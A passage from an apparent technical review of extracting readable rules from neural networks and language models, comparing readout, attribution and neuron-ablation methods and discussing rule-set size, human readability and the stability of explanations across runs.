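Here $\pi_1(v)$ is the share of texts in which variable $v$ is true among those the classifier puts in class 1, and $\pi_0(v)$ is the same share for class 0. If "click" is true for 90% of the messages that the classifier labels as spam and 4% of the others, the gap is 0.86. When both classes count equally, a rule that uses only this variable has a fidelity of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 0.86 = 93\%$.

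The last step fits a rule to the classifier's predictions. The rule is either a logical formula with at most five terms, such as "amazing AND NOT bad", or a scorecard, which gives each variable a positive or negative weight and predicts class 1 if the sum is above zero. Most of the published results use scorecards, which are readable but aren't strictly IF-THEN rules.

| Task | 16 words found in the text | Formula with up to five terms | Scorecard with 16 variables |
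|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| **Average fidelity** | **71.7%** | **86.0%** | **88.8%** |

A single variable reproduces 76.7% of the decisions on average. The comparison in the first column uses the same ranking and kind of scorecard, but its variables record which words the text contains. The hidden states are clearly the better source. Their variables don't simply detect the words they are named after, since only about one in ten activations occurs in a text that contains the word. In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the lens finds "amazing" at the word "soooo". The variables "bad" and "worse" are also active and have more weight, so the scorecard correctly predicts that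 the classifier will call the tweet negative.

Because J-Miner ranks variables one at a time, it would drop two variables that are informative only as a pair, as in XOR. Greedy trees have the same problem. When Gao and colleagues replaced the two top-ranked variables with the best pair from an exhaustive search, average fidelity rose only from 81.1% to 82.1%. However, the search covered only rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and no such rule can represent XOR.

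### Are these the variables the classifier relies on?

A good explanation of a classifier should also predict its mistakes. Across the six tasks, the classifiers got 281 test examples wrong. The scorecards were much less reliable on these errors than on the classifiers' decisions overall, but they still reproduced 66.2% of them, compared with 50.9% for the scorecards based on words in the text.

Gao and colleagues then refitted the weights to the true labels, keeping the same variables. Fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the refitted scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the errors. Almost all of the rules' information about the classifier seems to come from the readouts, and very little from fitting the weights to its predictions.

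High fidelity also does not settle which readout to use. On four of the tasks, Gao and colleagues tried two alternatives: the same lens without the matrix $J_\ell$, and sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a hidden state down into thousands of mostly inactive features. Average fidelity was 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% without the matrix and 91.7% with the autoencoders. They prefer the Jacobian lens because 63 of its 64 selected variables are complete English words, compared with 24 of 64 without the matrix. That is a good reason if people will read the rules, but it does not show which variables the classifier relies on. The problem of correlated features therefore also arises deeper in the network.

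To test for causes more directly, Gao and colleagues deleted words from each text and checked whether the classifier's output moved in the predicted direction. They chose the words at which the lens had found the variable that contributed most to the scorecard's result. The output moved as predicted in about 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of words at random. The improvement held for all six tasks, so the readouts do identify words that affect the output. But 61% is not very high for a prediction with two possible outcomes, and deleting words usually changes several variables at once. In one toxic comment, deleting "dark" and "shameless" switched off "hate" along with three other variables. Gao and colleagues therefore don't present the test as a measure of any single variable's effect.

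### Higher fidelity with less faithful variables

Another J-Miner experiment is an unusually clear example of fidelity and alignment moving in opposite directions. To run the scorecards without the original classifier, Gao and colleagues trained a smaller language model, called the reader, to predict from a text which of the 16 variables would be true inside the classifier. The scorecard, with its weights frozen, then turned these predictions into a decision.

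They trained the reader in two ways. In the first, it learned only to reproduce the variables. In the second, it also learned to imitate the classifier's decisions, through an extra output that they removed after training.

| | Classifier's own variables | Reader trained on variables only | Reader trained on variables and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 88.8% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| Recovery of the variables (macro-F1) | – | 0.686 | 0.655 |
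| Wrong variables per text, out of 16 | 0 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Decisions that the reader's variables correct | – | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Decisions that the reader's variables spoil | – | 4.8% | 3.9% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the variables. In all six tasks, the second reader had higher fidelity than the first but lower recovery of the variables. The changes were largest for sarcasm, where fidelity rose from 84.8% to 89.3% and recovery fell from 0.466 to 0.363.

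This can happen because the reader's mistakes usually move the score toward the classifier's decision. When the first reader processed the tweet about *Twilight*, it missed "amazing" and switched on seven more negative variables that were inactive in the classifier. The score fell from −2.3 to −8.8. This was a much worse account of the classifier's hidden states, but the decision remained correct and became harder to overturn. Of all changes in the score, 86% were in the direction of the classifier's decision with the first reader and 91% with the second.

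All three columns of the table use the same scorecard, with the same variable names and weights. Only the link between the names and the classifier's hidden states changes, becoming weaker from one column to the next. Someone who chose between the three by fidelity would pick the one whose stated reasons are most often wrong. A copy of the reader that skipped the scorecard and predicted the decision directly reached 92.8%, about the same as the scorecard in the last column.

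### MechaRule: neurons whose removal changes the behaviour

A readout can show that a hidden state contains some information, but later layers may not use it. Researchers can test whether they do by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with a neutral value, such as its average, and checking whether the output changes. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich based a rule-extraction method, MechaRule, on this test. They presented it in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026.

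Their main example is arithmetic with numbers from 0 to 299. The rules don't predict the model's answer. They describe when a particular neuron matters for getting it right:

1. **Find rules for success.** A language model looks at correct and wrong answers and proposes conditions that might separate them, such as "first operand divisible by 3" or "result between 175 and 200". A rule learner combines the useful ones.
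2. **Narrow the search.** A fast attribution method scores the model's internal components and discards those with no apparent influence. In one of the models this left 43,008 neurons.
3. **Ablate groups of neurons.** If removing a whole group changes too few answers, drop the group. Otherwise split it in half and test both halves, down to single neurons. The method keeps a neuron if removing it appears to change at least 20% of the answers, either where the rule from step 1 applies or where it doesn't.
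4. **Write a rule for each neuron.** The rule learner now predicts which answers change when that neuron is missing.

The group tests greatly reduce the number of ablations. If one neuron out of 1,024 matters and no group without it passes the test, the search needs one initial test and then two tests in each of 10 rounds, for a total of 21 ablations instead of 1,024. This assumes that a neuron's effect remains visible when the method also removes its neighbours.

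Sovrano and colleagues checked the assumption by ablating every candidate neuron separately in a few cases where this was feasible. On arithmetic, MechaRule found 480 of the 803 neurons that passed the 20% threshold, and 97 of the 101 whose removal changed at least half of the answers. It needed at most about 4% as many ablations as the exhaustive check. MechaRule found 77% of the neurons whose removal spoils correct answers, but only 12% of those whose removal corrects wrong ones.

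| Model | Answers correct without ablation | Neurons found | Neurons with a good rule on held-out data | Wrong answers that some ablation corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 11.7% |

A rule counts as good here if its correlation with the actual changes is at least 0.70, where 1 is a perfect prediction. In all three models, every correct answer depended on at least one of the neurons found. GPT-J solved only 2% of the problems, so this result is less impressive for that model. The 114 good rules for Qwen2-7B also need some caution, because only 41 reached the same standard when Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored rules on all the data. In the other main task, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, the method also found neurons whose removal changes the outcome.

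As a control, Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the labels before step 1, so that the rules had no connection to the model's successes. Across both tasks and all three models, the number of neurons with a good rule fell from 399 to 124. When they searched without rules, grouping the examples by the similarity of their hidden states, the number was 342. Meaningful rules therefore help to locate the neurons, but grouping by hidden states provides most of the same benefit.

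They also tested the two Qwen models on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that count shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. When they ablated neurons only while the model wrote its answer, as in the main experiments, they found no reliable candidates. When they also ablated neurons while the model read the question, 23 neurons in Qwen2-7B each had a rule that performed well on held-out data.

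### What each kind of evidence can establish

The MechaRule experiments directly compare attribution and intervention. For Qwen2-7B on arithmetic, 37 of the 50 neurons with the highest attribution scores were in layer 27, near the output, and none were in layers 3 and 4. Of the 50 neurons with the strongest effect under ablation, 42 were in layers 3 and 4. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that attribution favours neurons close to the output, while ablation finds those necessary for the answer. These scores are for neurons, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the input features in CFIRE, but it is a reason not to treat a high attribution score as proof that removing something would change the output.

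| | Attribution (CFIRE) | Readout (J-Miner) | Intervention (MechaRule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can establish | that an attribution method credits certain inputs | that the hidden states contain information which predicts the decision | that the output changes when a neuron is missing |
| Leaves open | whether the credit is right when inputs are correlated | whether later layers use the information | which other neurons could do the same job, and whether the rule names the right trigger |
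| Access needed | inputs and outputs, for SHAP and LIME | hidden states | hidden states, and the ability to change them |
| Main cost | one attribution for every sample | fitting the lens, then running the model to get the variables | hundreds of ablations, each on many examples |

Interventions provide the strongest evidence, but they can still miss neurons. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, removing both changes the answer, so their group passes the test. Removing one at a time doesn't change it, so MechaRule keeps neither. The results also depend on the value used to replace a neuron's activation. An average activation may never occur in the model, like the impossible patients that shuffling creates. When Sovrano and colleagues used the nearest activation that had occurred, the number of neurons in Qwen2-7B with at least one rule fell from 135 to 50.

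They also require the most computation. In tests with the smaller Qwen model, a search took 824 group ablations on average, each using up to 128 examples, for a total of up to 105,000 runs of the model. Raising the threshold from 20% to 50% reduced the average to 225 ablations, but it also reduced the number of neurons with a rule from 37 to 15.

The rule in a MechaRule explanation has weaker support than the claim that the neuron matters. Ablation shows that the neuron matters, but the rule learner chooses the rule's conditions by how well they predict the changes ablation causes. If a neuron responds to large results, a rule about large first operands will often fit nearly as well, because the two tend to occur together. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the problem, for instance by keeping the first operand large and making the result small, and check whether the neuron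 still matters.

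## When is a rule set too large to explain a network?

A rule set can test exactly the variables a network relies on and still be too long for anyone to read. A surrogate with thousands of rules clearly fails as an explanation, but the exact limit is harder to set, partly because researchers measure size in different ways.

### Ways of counting size

Hemker and colleagues count the terms in all the rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported the number of rules and their average length. Dash and colleagues charge each rule one plus its number of terms, which amounts to adding the rules and the terms together. These measures disagree about which surrogate of the FICO credit network is the smallest:

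| | Bayesian Rule Sets | CGX-dec | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | **3.1** | 5.1 | 161.0 |
| Terms | 18.0 | **13.4** | 298.0 |
| Terms per rule | 5.8 | 2.6 | **1.9** |
| Rules plus terms | 21.1 | **18.5** | 459.0 |

Average rule length is the least useful number on its own, since ECLAIRE has the shortest rules but by far the largest rule set. The other two methods are closer in size, but their order also reverses on one of the breast cancer datasets, where Bayesian Rule Sets needs fewer rules than CGX-dec (5.1 against 6.8) but more terms (40.3 against 32.2). Hemker and colleagues write that Bayesian Rule Sets uses more than twice as many terms as CGX on every dataset, but their results contradict this for the two datasets with this reversal. On those, it uses 34% and 25% more terms than CGX-dec, and less than twice as many as the smaller CGX-ped.

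Reporting several counts avoids the problem. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) does this to show whether a low total comes from few rules or short ones. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) limits both the length of each rule and the total number of terms, so that one very long rule can't use up all the terms.

None of these counts includes the number of distinct features or the number of rules that apply to a single sample. Ten terms about age and income are probably easier to take in than ten terms about ten different blood values. Someone who wants to understand one loan decision needs to read only those of ECLAIRE's 161 rules that apply to the applicant.

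Counts are also hard to compare across formats. In a decision list, people read the rules in order and stop at the first one that applies, so the third rule has the unstated condition that the first two don't apply. Dash and colleagues therefore don't consider the size of a list or tree directly comparable to that of a rule set.

### The trade-off between size and fidelity

A larger rule set can usually copy a network more closely. A surrogate is on the Pareto frontier if no other surrogate is better on size or fidelity without being worse on the other. On FICO, CGX-ped reaches a fidelity of 91.1% with 9.6 terms, and CGX-dec reaches 92.4% with 13.4. Both are on the frontier, and the reader has to decide whether 1.3 percentage points of fidelity are worth 40% more terms. Bayesian Rule Sets is not on the frontier, because it has lower fidelity (84.8%) and more terms (18) than either. But if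 we count rules instead of terms, it is on the frontier, because it has the fewest rules.

The frontier starts with the empty rule set, which puts every sample in the default class. This rule set can score well when the other classes are rare. In the breast cancer dataset mentioned above, only 8.7% of patients have the rarer type of tumour, so an empty rule set would be right for 91.3% of patients, compared with 90.2% for CGX-dec. If the network also predicts the rare type for about 9% of patients, the empty rule set would have a fidelity of about 91%, compared with 89.6% for CGX-dec. A doctor would learn nothing about the rare type from the empty rule set, so we need to know its fidelity to judge whether the fidelity of a larger rule set is informative.

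*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) adds coverage as a third quantity. Coverage here means the region of inputs that the surrogate is supposed to describe, not the share of samples that satisfy its rules. A surrogate that has to imitate the network only for patients over 60, for example, can be smaller at the same fidelity or more faithful at the same size. In the extreme case of a tiny region around one patient, a very simple model fits almost perfectly but is of little use for anyone else.

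In one experiment, Poyiadzi and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a circle around a single sample and fitted a linear classifier to a network's predictions for those points. As they shrank the circle, fidelity rose, and the weight of the first feature changed from positive to negative. Raising this feature therefore makes class 1 more likely according to the broad explanation but less likely according to the narrow one. The experiment used toy data, but it shows that reducing coverage can change the content of an explanation as well as its length.

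### A penalty or a hard bound

On the four XOR points, a penalty on size and a hard bound led to different rule sets. The reason is that a penalty can't reach every point on the frontier. Suppose the best rule sets of three sizes are these, and the method maximises fidelity minus the penalty times the number of terms:

| Terms | Fidelity | Score with a penalty of 1.0 per term | Score with a penalty of 1.4 per term |
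|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 75 | **73** |
| 10 | 84% | 74 | 70 |
| 15 | 92% | **77** | 71 |

The largest rule set scores best when the penalty is below 1.2, and the smallest scores best when it is above 1.2. The middle rule set is the best choice for someone who can accept at most ten terms, but it can only be selected by setting a limit of ten terms, not by changing the penalty.

A bound is also easier to choose, since a doctor can understand "at most ten terms" but probably not "1.2 points of fidelity per term". However, a method with only a bound will keep adding terms up to the limit, even if the tenth term corrects just one sample. Dash and colleagues note that a method can use a bound and a penalty together, and a small penalty would prevent this.

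The same choice exists for other readable models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes linear regression methods that cap the number of features and others that penalise it. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that users can treat any of their three quantities as a requirement. For example, a hospital could require 95% fidelity and then see how size and coverage trade off.

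### What length does to readers

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues made one of the first attempts to find out how many rules people can use in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). They measured how accurately, quickly and confidently people answered questions about a model. Larger models led to more mistakes, slower answers and less confidence, although the link was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that models become impractical beyond some threshold of complexity. Among the formats tested, people did best with decision tables.

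In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rule sets by hand and varied one kind of complexity at a time. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. The participants read rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. They then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether it would still be right after a change in the inputs. The table shows how much longer correct answers took when each kind of complexity increased.

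| One more... | Extra seconds, medical version | Extra seconds, food version |
|---|---|---|
| line in the rule set (2 to 10 lines) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

Extra lines were cheap, and new concepts cost about five times as much. None of these changes had a significant effect on correctness. Lage and colleagues had asked people to put accuracy first, so they think that any difficulty showed up as time. (Their text and their table of significance tests disagree about whether the effect of extra lines was significant in the food version or the medical one.)

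If each additional line kept adding one second, going from 5 rules to ECLAIRE's 161 would add about two and a half minutes to every question. But the longest rule set in the experiment had ten lines, and it seems unlikely that people would stay as accurate with 161 rules.

The reader's purpose in using the rules also matters. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a change in the inputs than to make simple predictions, and they got more of them wrong. This is a problem for surrogates, because "would I have got the loan with a higher income?" is a question about a change in the inputs.

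The result on concepts is also relevant to decompositional methods. xDNN(ASP) keeps its rules about hidden units and refers back to them, while DeepRED and ECLAIRE rewrite everything in terms of the inputs. Keeping the linked rules may not make them easier to read, since people in the experiment were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full than when they named it and defined it separately. But the written-out rules in the experiment were short, and substitution in a deep network may not keep them short.

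In a newer study, *How Simple Can It Get* (2026), people read four versions of a model for loans and for online fraud: an equation and three simplified rules. For every version, 92 to 100% of the answers correctly identified how a feature affected the prediction. People found the rules easier than the equation but disagreed about which rule they would use. In 57% of cases, finance and risk professionals chose a rule that gives the direction of each effect, while AI researchers chose rules based on points in 72%. A single size limit or format is therefore unlikely to suit every reader.

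### When people prefer longer rules

Researchers have measured plausibility as well as speed and correctness. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) asked online workers in the US, the UK and Canada which of two machine-generated rules was more plausible. Each pair had one short and one long rule that covered similar numbers of samples. From 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs, they calculated the correlation between length and preference, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that people always favour the longer rule.

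| Subject of the rules | Correlation | Correlation after a check on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Films | −0.01 | – |

Shorter rules were not significantly more popular in any of the four subjects. The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether some workers may have misread "and" in the rules. "We invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both, and workers who read a rule this way would think each extra term widened it. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore added entry questions that people could answer only if they knew that all the terms must hold. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. With these questions, 31% and 44% of workers failed the entry quiz for the two subjects,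 compared with 11% and 13% without them, so apparently many people misread even short rules.

In a third experiment, workers saw how often each rule was right and how many samples it covered. They preferred rules that were right more often but ignored the number of samples. Long rules tend to cover few samples, so readers may trust them too much.

The mushroom data suggest why people can find longer rules appealing. The rule "IF the odour is foul THEN poisonous" covers 2,160 mushrooms and is never wrong. A five-term rule about the veil, gills, bruises, ring and stalk covers 2,192, also without error, and Fürnkranz and colleagues find it more convincing. They also cite medical experts who rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. In another study they cite, 100 students found larger models more understandable when they knew the subject, but preferred smaller ones when they didn't.

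This evidence matters for a surrogate only if the extra terms describe the network. If the network uses only odour, the five-term rule is the worse explanation, even if it sounds plausible. The bail study showed how easily a plausible explanation can mislead. But if the network combines several redundant features, the longer rule is more faithful, and a method that always selects the shortest rule will miss it.

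### Overlap and conflict

Even a short rule set can be confusing if rules for different classes apply to the same sample. CFIRE's rule sets often have this problem. On the Ionosphere dataset, those built from SHAP scores had only 2.4 rules on average, among the fewest in the experiment, yet rules for both classes applied to 88.4% of the test samples. For those samples, a reader who sees only the rules can't tell which of them CFIRE will follow.

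In their 2026 follow-up, Müller and colleagues tried to remove the conflicts by pruning:

1. For every sample used in extraction, find the rule that decides the prediction.
2. Count how many samples each rule decides.
3. Delete rules, starting with those that decide the fewest samples, as long as agreement with the network doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance.

With a tolerance of zero, this deletes only rules that never determine the output. Müller and colleagues tested tolerances of zero and 5% on 2,100 rule sets, derived from 700 networks using three attribution methods.

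| Attribution method | Rules removed, no tolerance | Drop in conflicts, no tolerance | Rules removed, 5% tolerance | Drop in conflicts, 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 15.5% | 20.6% | 45.4% | 47.0% |
| LIME | 7.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% | 31.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.6% | 5.4% | 31.1% | 32.3% |

Pruning removed between 31% and 45% of the rules, yet the average F1 score on new samples changed by less than 0.1% in every case. The removed rules were therefore nearly useless for prediction, even though CFIRE's rule sets are already short. Results varied widely between networks, however, and on some tasks the remaining rules still conflicted. On an artificial dataset called Autouniv, for example, between 30% and 50% of samples matched rules for more than one class after pruning.

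When rules are pruned by the number of samples they decide, a rule that decides only two patients will be among the first removed, even though it may be the only description of how the network treats a rare condition. An average score can't show this risk.

Other formats avoid conflict by design. CGX produces rules for one class only, so its rules can overlap but never contradict each other. The paths of a decision tree typically don't overlap, so readers don't have to work out the result of a vote, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) considers trees inherently more interpretable for this reason.

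Making rules mutually exclusive makes them longer. For example, a network might predict class 1 when at least one of ten warning signs is present. Ten one-term rules describe this network completely, but they overlap a lot. If the rules have to be exclusive, as in a decision tree, the second rule needs an extra term for the absence of the first sign, the third needs two extra terms for the absence of the first two, and so on. This raises the total from 10 terms to 55. A method that minimises terms will therefore tend to choose overlapping rules.

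### Can a short rule set describe a complicated network?

For some networks, no short and faithful rule set exists. The parity task, where the class is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, gives an exact lower bound. Suppose a rule for class 1 leaves out one of the $n$ inputs. Flipping that input changes the correct class, but the rule still applies, so it must be wrong for one of the two samples. A rule that is never wrong therefore has to test all $n$ inputs, which means that it covers just one sample. There are $2^{n-1}$ samples with an odd number of ones, and each needs its own rule:

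$$\text{rules} = 2^{\,n-1}, \qquad \text{terms} = n\,2^{\,n-1}$$

With one rule for each input pattern that has an odd number of ones, a rule set for 8 binary inputs has 128 rules and 1,024 terms, and one for 20 inputs has 524,288 rules. A network can compute the same function for 8 inputs with only eight hidden units. Unit $k$ switches on when at least $k$ inputs are 1, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. The result is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even.

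Settling for an approximation doesn't help much. Any rule that leaves out an input covers exactly as many odd samples as even ones, so on its own it gains nothing over guessing. Several rules together can gain something, but only where a rule or an overlap between rules fixes every input. With $m$ rules there are at most $2^m - 1$ such combinations, and each can improve the balance by one sample at most. If all inputs are equally common, then

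$$\text{fidelity} \le \frac12 + \frac{2^m - 1}{2^n}$$

For 20 inputs, any set of ten rules, however long, has a fidelity of at most 50.1%.

Networks trained on real data seem to be far from this extreme. The FICO results show that about ten terms can reproduce nine out of ten of a network's decisions. *NN2Rules* (2022) extracted rule sets from networks and found that they contained only a small fraction of the maximum number of rules that could be necessary. For categorical features, this maximum is the product of the numbers of categories, so ten features with four categories each allow about a million rules. *NN2Rules* also uses a stricter benchmark, the number of distinct positive samples in the training data. A rule set with more rules than that is too large to summarise those data, because a list of the samples would be shorter.

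Still, with a fidelity of 92.4%, the rules disagree with the network on about one applicant in 13, and these cases may be important. The network's behaviour may be complicated precisely where it differs from a simple model.

The parity bound also depends on which terms the rules can use. If "the number of ones is odd" counted as a single term, one rule would be enough. A richer vocabulary can shorten any rule set in this way, but it moves the difficulty into the terms, so the size of the rule set no longer reflects it. As a joke example, Fürnkranz and colleagues give driving directions that are very short but nearly impossible to follow: take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents.

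### Size and computing time

A rule set can be too long because of a lower bound on its size or because of a limit on computing time. No algorithm can find a short rule set for parity, because there isn't one. When a short rule set exists but is hard to find, a faster computer or a better solver helps. The search problem in column generation is NP-hard, but Vidal and Ferry stress that this doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice. They report that leading solvers for this kind of problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. Fast methods such as ECLAIRE can still return very long rule sets.

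When a method returns 161 rules, users normally can't tell whether the network is complicated or the search was poor. Column generation can help distinguish the two by giving a lower bound on the loss of any rule set within a size limit $C$. Dash and colleagues show how to calculate such a bound even if the search stops early. Each rule counts for at least 2 toward the limit, so at most $C/2$ rules fit, and each can lower the loss by at most the magnitude of the best reduced cost found in the pricing problem. If $C$ is 20, the current loss of the relaxation is 300 and the best reduced cost is −12, then no rule set within the limit can have a loss below $300 - 10 \times 12 = 180$.

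If 180 is too much, a complexity of 20 is not enough for these samples and thresholds, and a longer search won't change this. The calculation requires an exact solution to the pricing problem, so it is practical only for fairly small datasets. It also bounds the Hamming loss, not the number of disagreements with the network. Hemker and colleagues don't report such bounds for CGX, so their experiments show how small a rule set can be at a given fidelity, but not whether a smaller one would have done as well.

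## When do two runs give the same explanation?

Even a short rule set is hard to trust if a second extraction from the same network gives different rules. Hemker and colleagues therefore define stability as exact repetition. If $R(s)$ is the rule set that a method extracts with random seed $s$, the method is stable when, for any two seeds,

$$R(s_1) = R(s_2)$$

A program's seed is the number that starts its random-number generator, and it determines every random choice the program makes. Hemker and colleagues kept the data split and the trained network fixed and changed only the extraction method's seed. Both versions of CGX returned identical rules each time, but ECLAIRE's rules changed. The published example seems to come from the XOR task, because the paper refers to the same figure when it discusses the thresholds CGX found on that task.

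### Where ECLAIRE's randomness comes from

ECLAIRE's published algorithm has no random steps of its own, and C5.0 doesn't need random numbers to grow a tree.

The most likely source of differences between runs is winnowing, a C5.0 option that selects features before the tree grows. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues always switched it on, but it is off by default in the R version of C5.0, according to Kuhn and Quinlan's manual, *Package 'C50'*. When users don't set a seed, the R version draws a new one at random for every call. The manual lists one other option that clearly involves chance, training on a random part of the data, and this is also off by default. The manual doesn't explain how winnowing uses the seed, so attributing the differences to winnowing is still a guess.

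If the guess is right, the effect could be large on the breast cancer data. When two of the 1,000 genes carry nearly the same information, a run with one seed may keep the first gene, and a run with another seed may keep the second. ECLAIRE also calls C5.0 again for every hidden-layer rule, so two runs have many chances to diverge.

ECLAIRE would presumably pass the seed test if its code gave C5.0 the same seed every time. Its rules would be no better, and users would never see the different rules that other seeds would produce. The test therefore measures a property of the software and is only weak evidence of whether the explanation is robust.

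### The seed, the data and the network

Rules can change between runs for three reasons, and each calls for its own test.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What different rules would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the extraction method | data and network | the method's random choices affect the rules |
| Data sample used for extraction | network | the rules depend on which samples the method happened to see |
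| Network, through retraining | data | the new network works differently, or extraction has magnified a small difference |

Any method without random choices passes the seed test, however sensitive it is to the data. Suppose a tree learner chooses between two genes for its first split. Gene A classifies 81 of 100 patients correctly and gene B classifies 80, so the learner picks A. If we remove two patients whom only A classified correctly, A's score falls to 79 while B's stays at 80, and the learner picks B. Removing 2% of the data has changed the first split, and probably much of the tree below it.

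*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites Leo Breiman's observation that removing 2 to 3% of the training data can produce a quite different decision tree. It defines stability as robustness to such changes, because people often repeat an analysis after adding a small batch of new data.

They also require accuracy, since a model that always predicts the average is perfectly stable but useless. In the XOR experiments, for example, C5.0 used as a black-box method returned a single rule without conditions in all five runs, which made it more stable than any method that found rules with conditions.

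Hemker and colleagues' main experiments changed the data split and the network together, and they didn't test CGX with a change in the data sample alone. The size of CGX's rule sets varied in these experiments. On XOR, the pedagogical version returned 3.6 rules on average with a standard deviation of 1.8, which is 50% of the average, compared with 19% for ECLAIRE. The difference is partly because CGX's rule sets are so small that one additional rule is a large relative change. But a user who retrains the network on slightly different data shouldn't expect CGX to return the same rules.

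Researchers who study explanations of single predictions often define stability differently. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) makes small random changes to the sample being explained and checks whether the explanation stays similar. A global rule set is the same for every sample, so this test doesn't apply to it directly.

### How far CGX's guarantee extends

Hemker and colleagues say CGX is guaranteed to give identical explanations for the same network because the result doesn't depend on the rules column generation starts with. This is true only if there is a single best solution and the solver reaches it. On larger datasets, the time limits and random sampling that Dash and colleagues use can prevent the solver from reaching it.

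The whole procedure has a time limit of 10 or 20 minutes. A slower or busier computer completes fewer rounds in that time, so it may return different rules even with the same seed. When a search has more than a million entries in its constraints, the procedure also randomly selects samples and terms to reduce that number to about 100,000.

The breast cancer data would far exceed this limit. About 9,000 of the 18,000 possible terms are false for any one patient, so the constraints for all 1,980 patients have more than 20 million entries. Reducing these to 100,000 would leave fewer than 100 of the 18,000 terms in each search, and changing the seed would change which terms are left.

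Hemker and colleagues used an adapted version of this solver but don't state whether it keeps the time limits and the sampling. XOR is small enough for the solver to run without either, so we would learn little about the larger datasets from the seed test on XOR.

Even on XOR, the search may not always find the best rules. Hemker and colleagues also trained column generation on the true labels, and its accuracy averaged 81.1%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. The search apparently stopped too early in some runs. A tight size limit can't explain the errors, because the rule sets averaged 21.6 terms and four are enough. If the search can stop too early, CGX's repeatability depends on how the software makes choices during the search as well as on which rules are optimal.

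### Measuring partial agreement

Exact equality is a strict standard. If one run returns "IF $x_1 > 0.50$ THEN 1" and another returns "IF $x_1 > 0.51$ THEN 1", the test treats them as completely different. Yet if $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the two rules agree on 99% of samples. A run could also return this pair:

- IF $x_1 > 0.50$ AND $x_2 \le 0.3$ THEN 1
- IF $x_1 > 0.50$ AND $x_2 > 0.3$ THEN 1

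Together, these rules are logically equivalent to "IF $x_1 > 0.50$ THEN 1", but they fail the test too.

Bénard and colleagues use a graded measure instead, the Dice-Sørensen index. For two rule sets $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $|A \cap B|$ is the number of rules that appear in both. In a dataset of 887 passengers on the *Titanic*, their method SIRUS produced seven rules about who survived. When they repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, two runs shared five to six of the seven rules on average, which gives an index between 0.71 and 0.86. This was a fairly mild test, as any two of the training samples had eight ninths of their passengers in common.

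Another option is to compare how rules divide up the samples. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, use the Rand index, which looks at every pair of samples:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{n_{11} + n_{00}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs of samples that both trees put in the same group, and $n_{00}$ is the number that both put in different groups. The denominator is the total number of pairs among the $n$ samples.

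The simplest measure is the share of samples for which two surrogates $g_1$ and $g_2$ predict the same class:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[g_1(x_i) = g_2(x_i)\big]$$

The table compares "IF $x_1 > 0.50$ THEN 1" with four alternatives on 100 evenly spread samples. For the Rand index, samples form a group if the same rule applies to them. The feature $x_3$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$ and falls on the other side of 0.50 from $x_1$ for only two samples, one in each direction.

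| Rule set from the other run | Dice | Rand index | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0.51$ | 0 | 0.98 | 99% |
| the equivalent pair of rules above | 0 | 0.89 | 100% |
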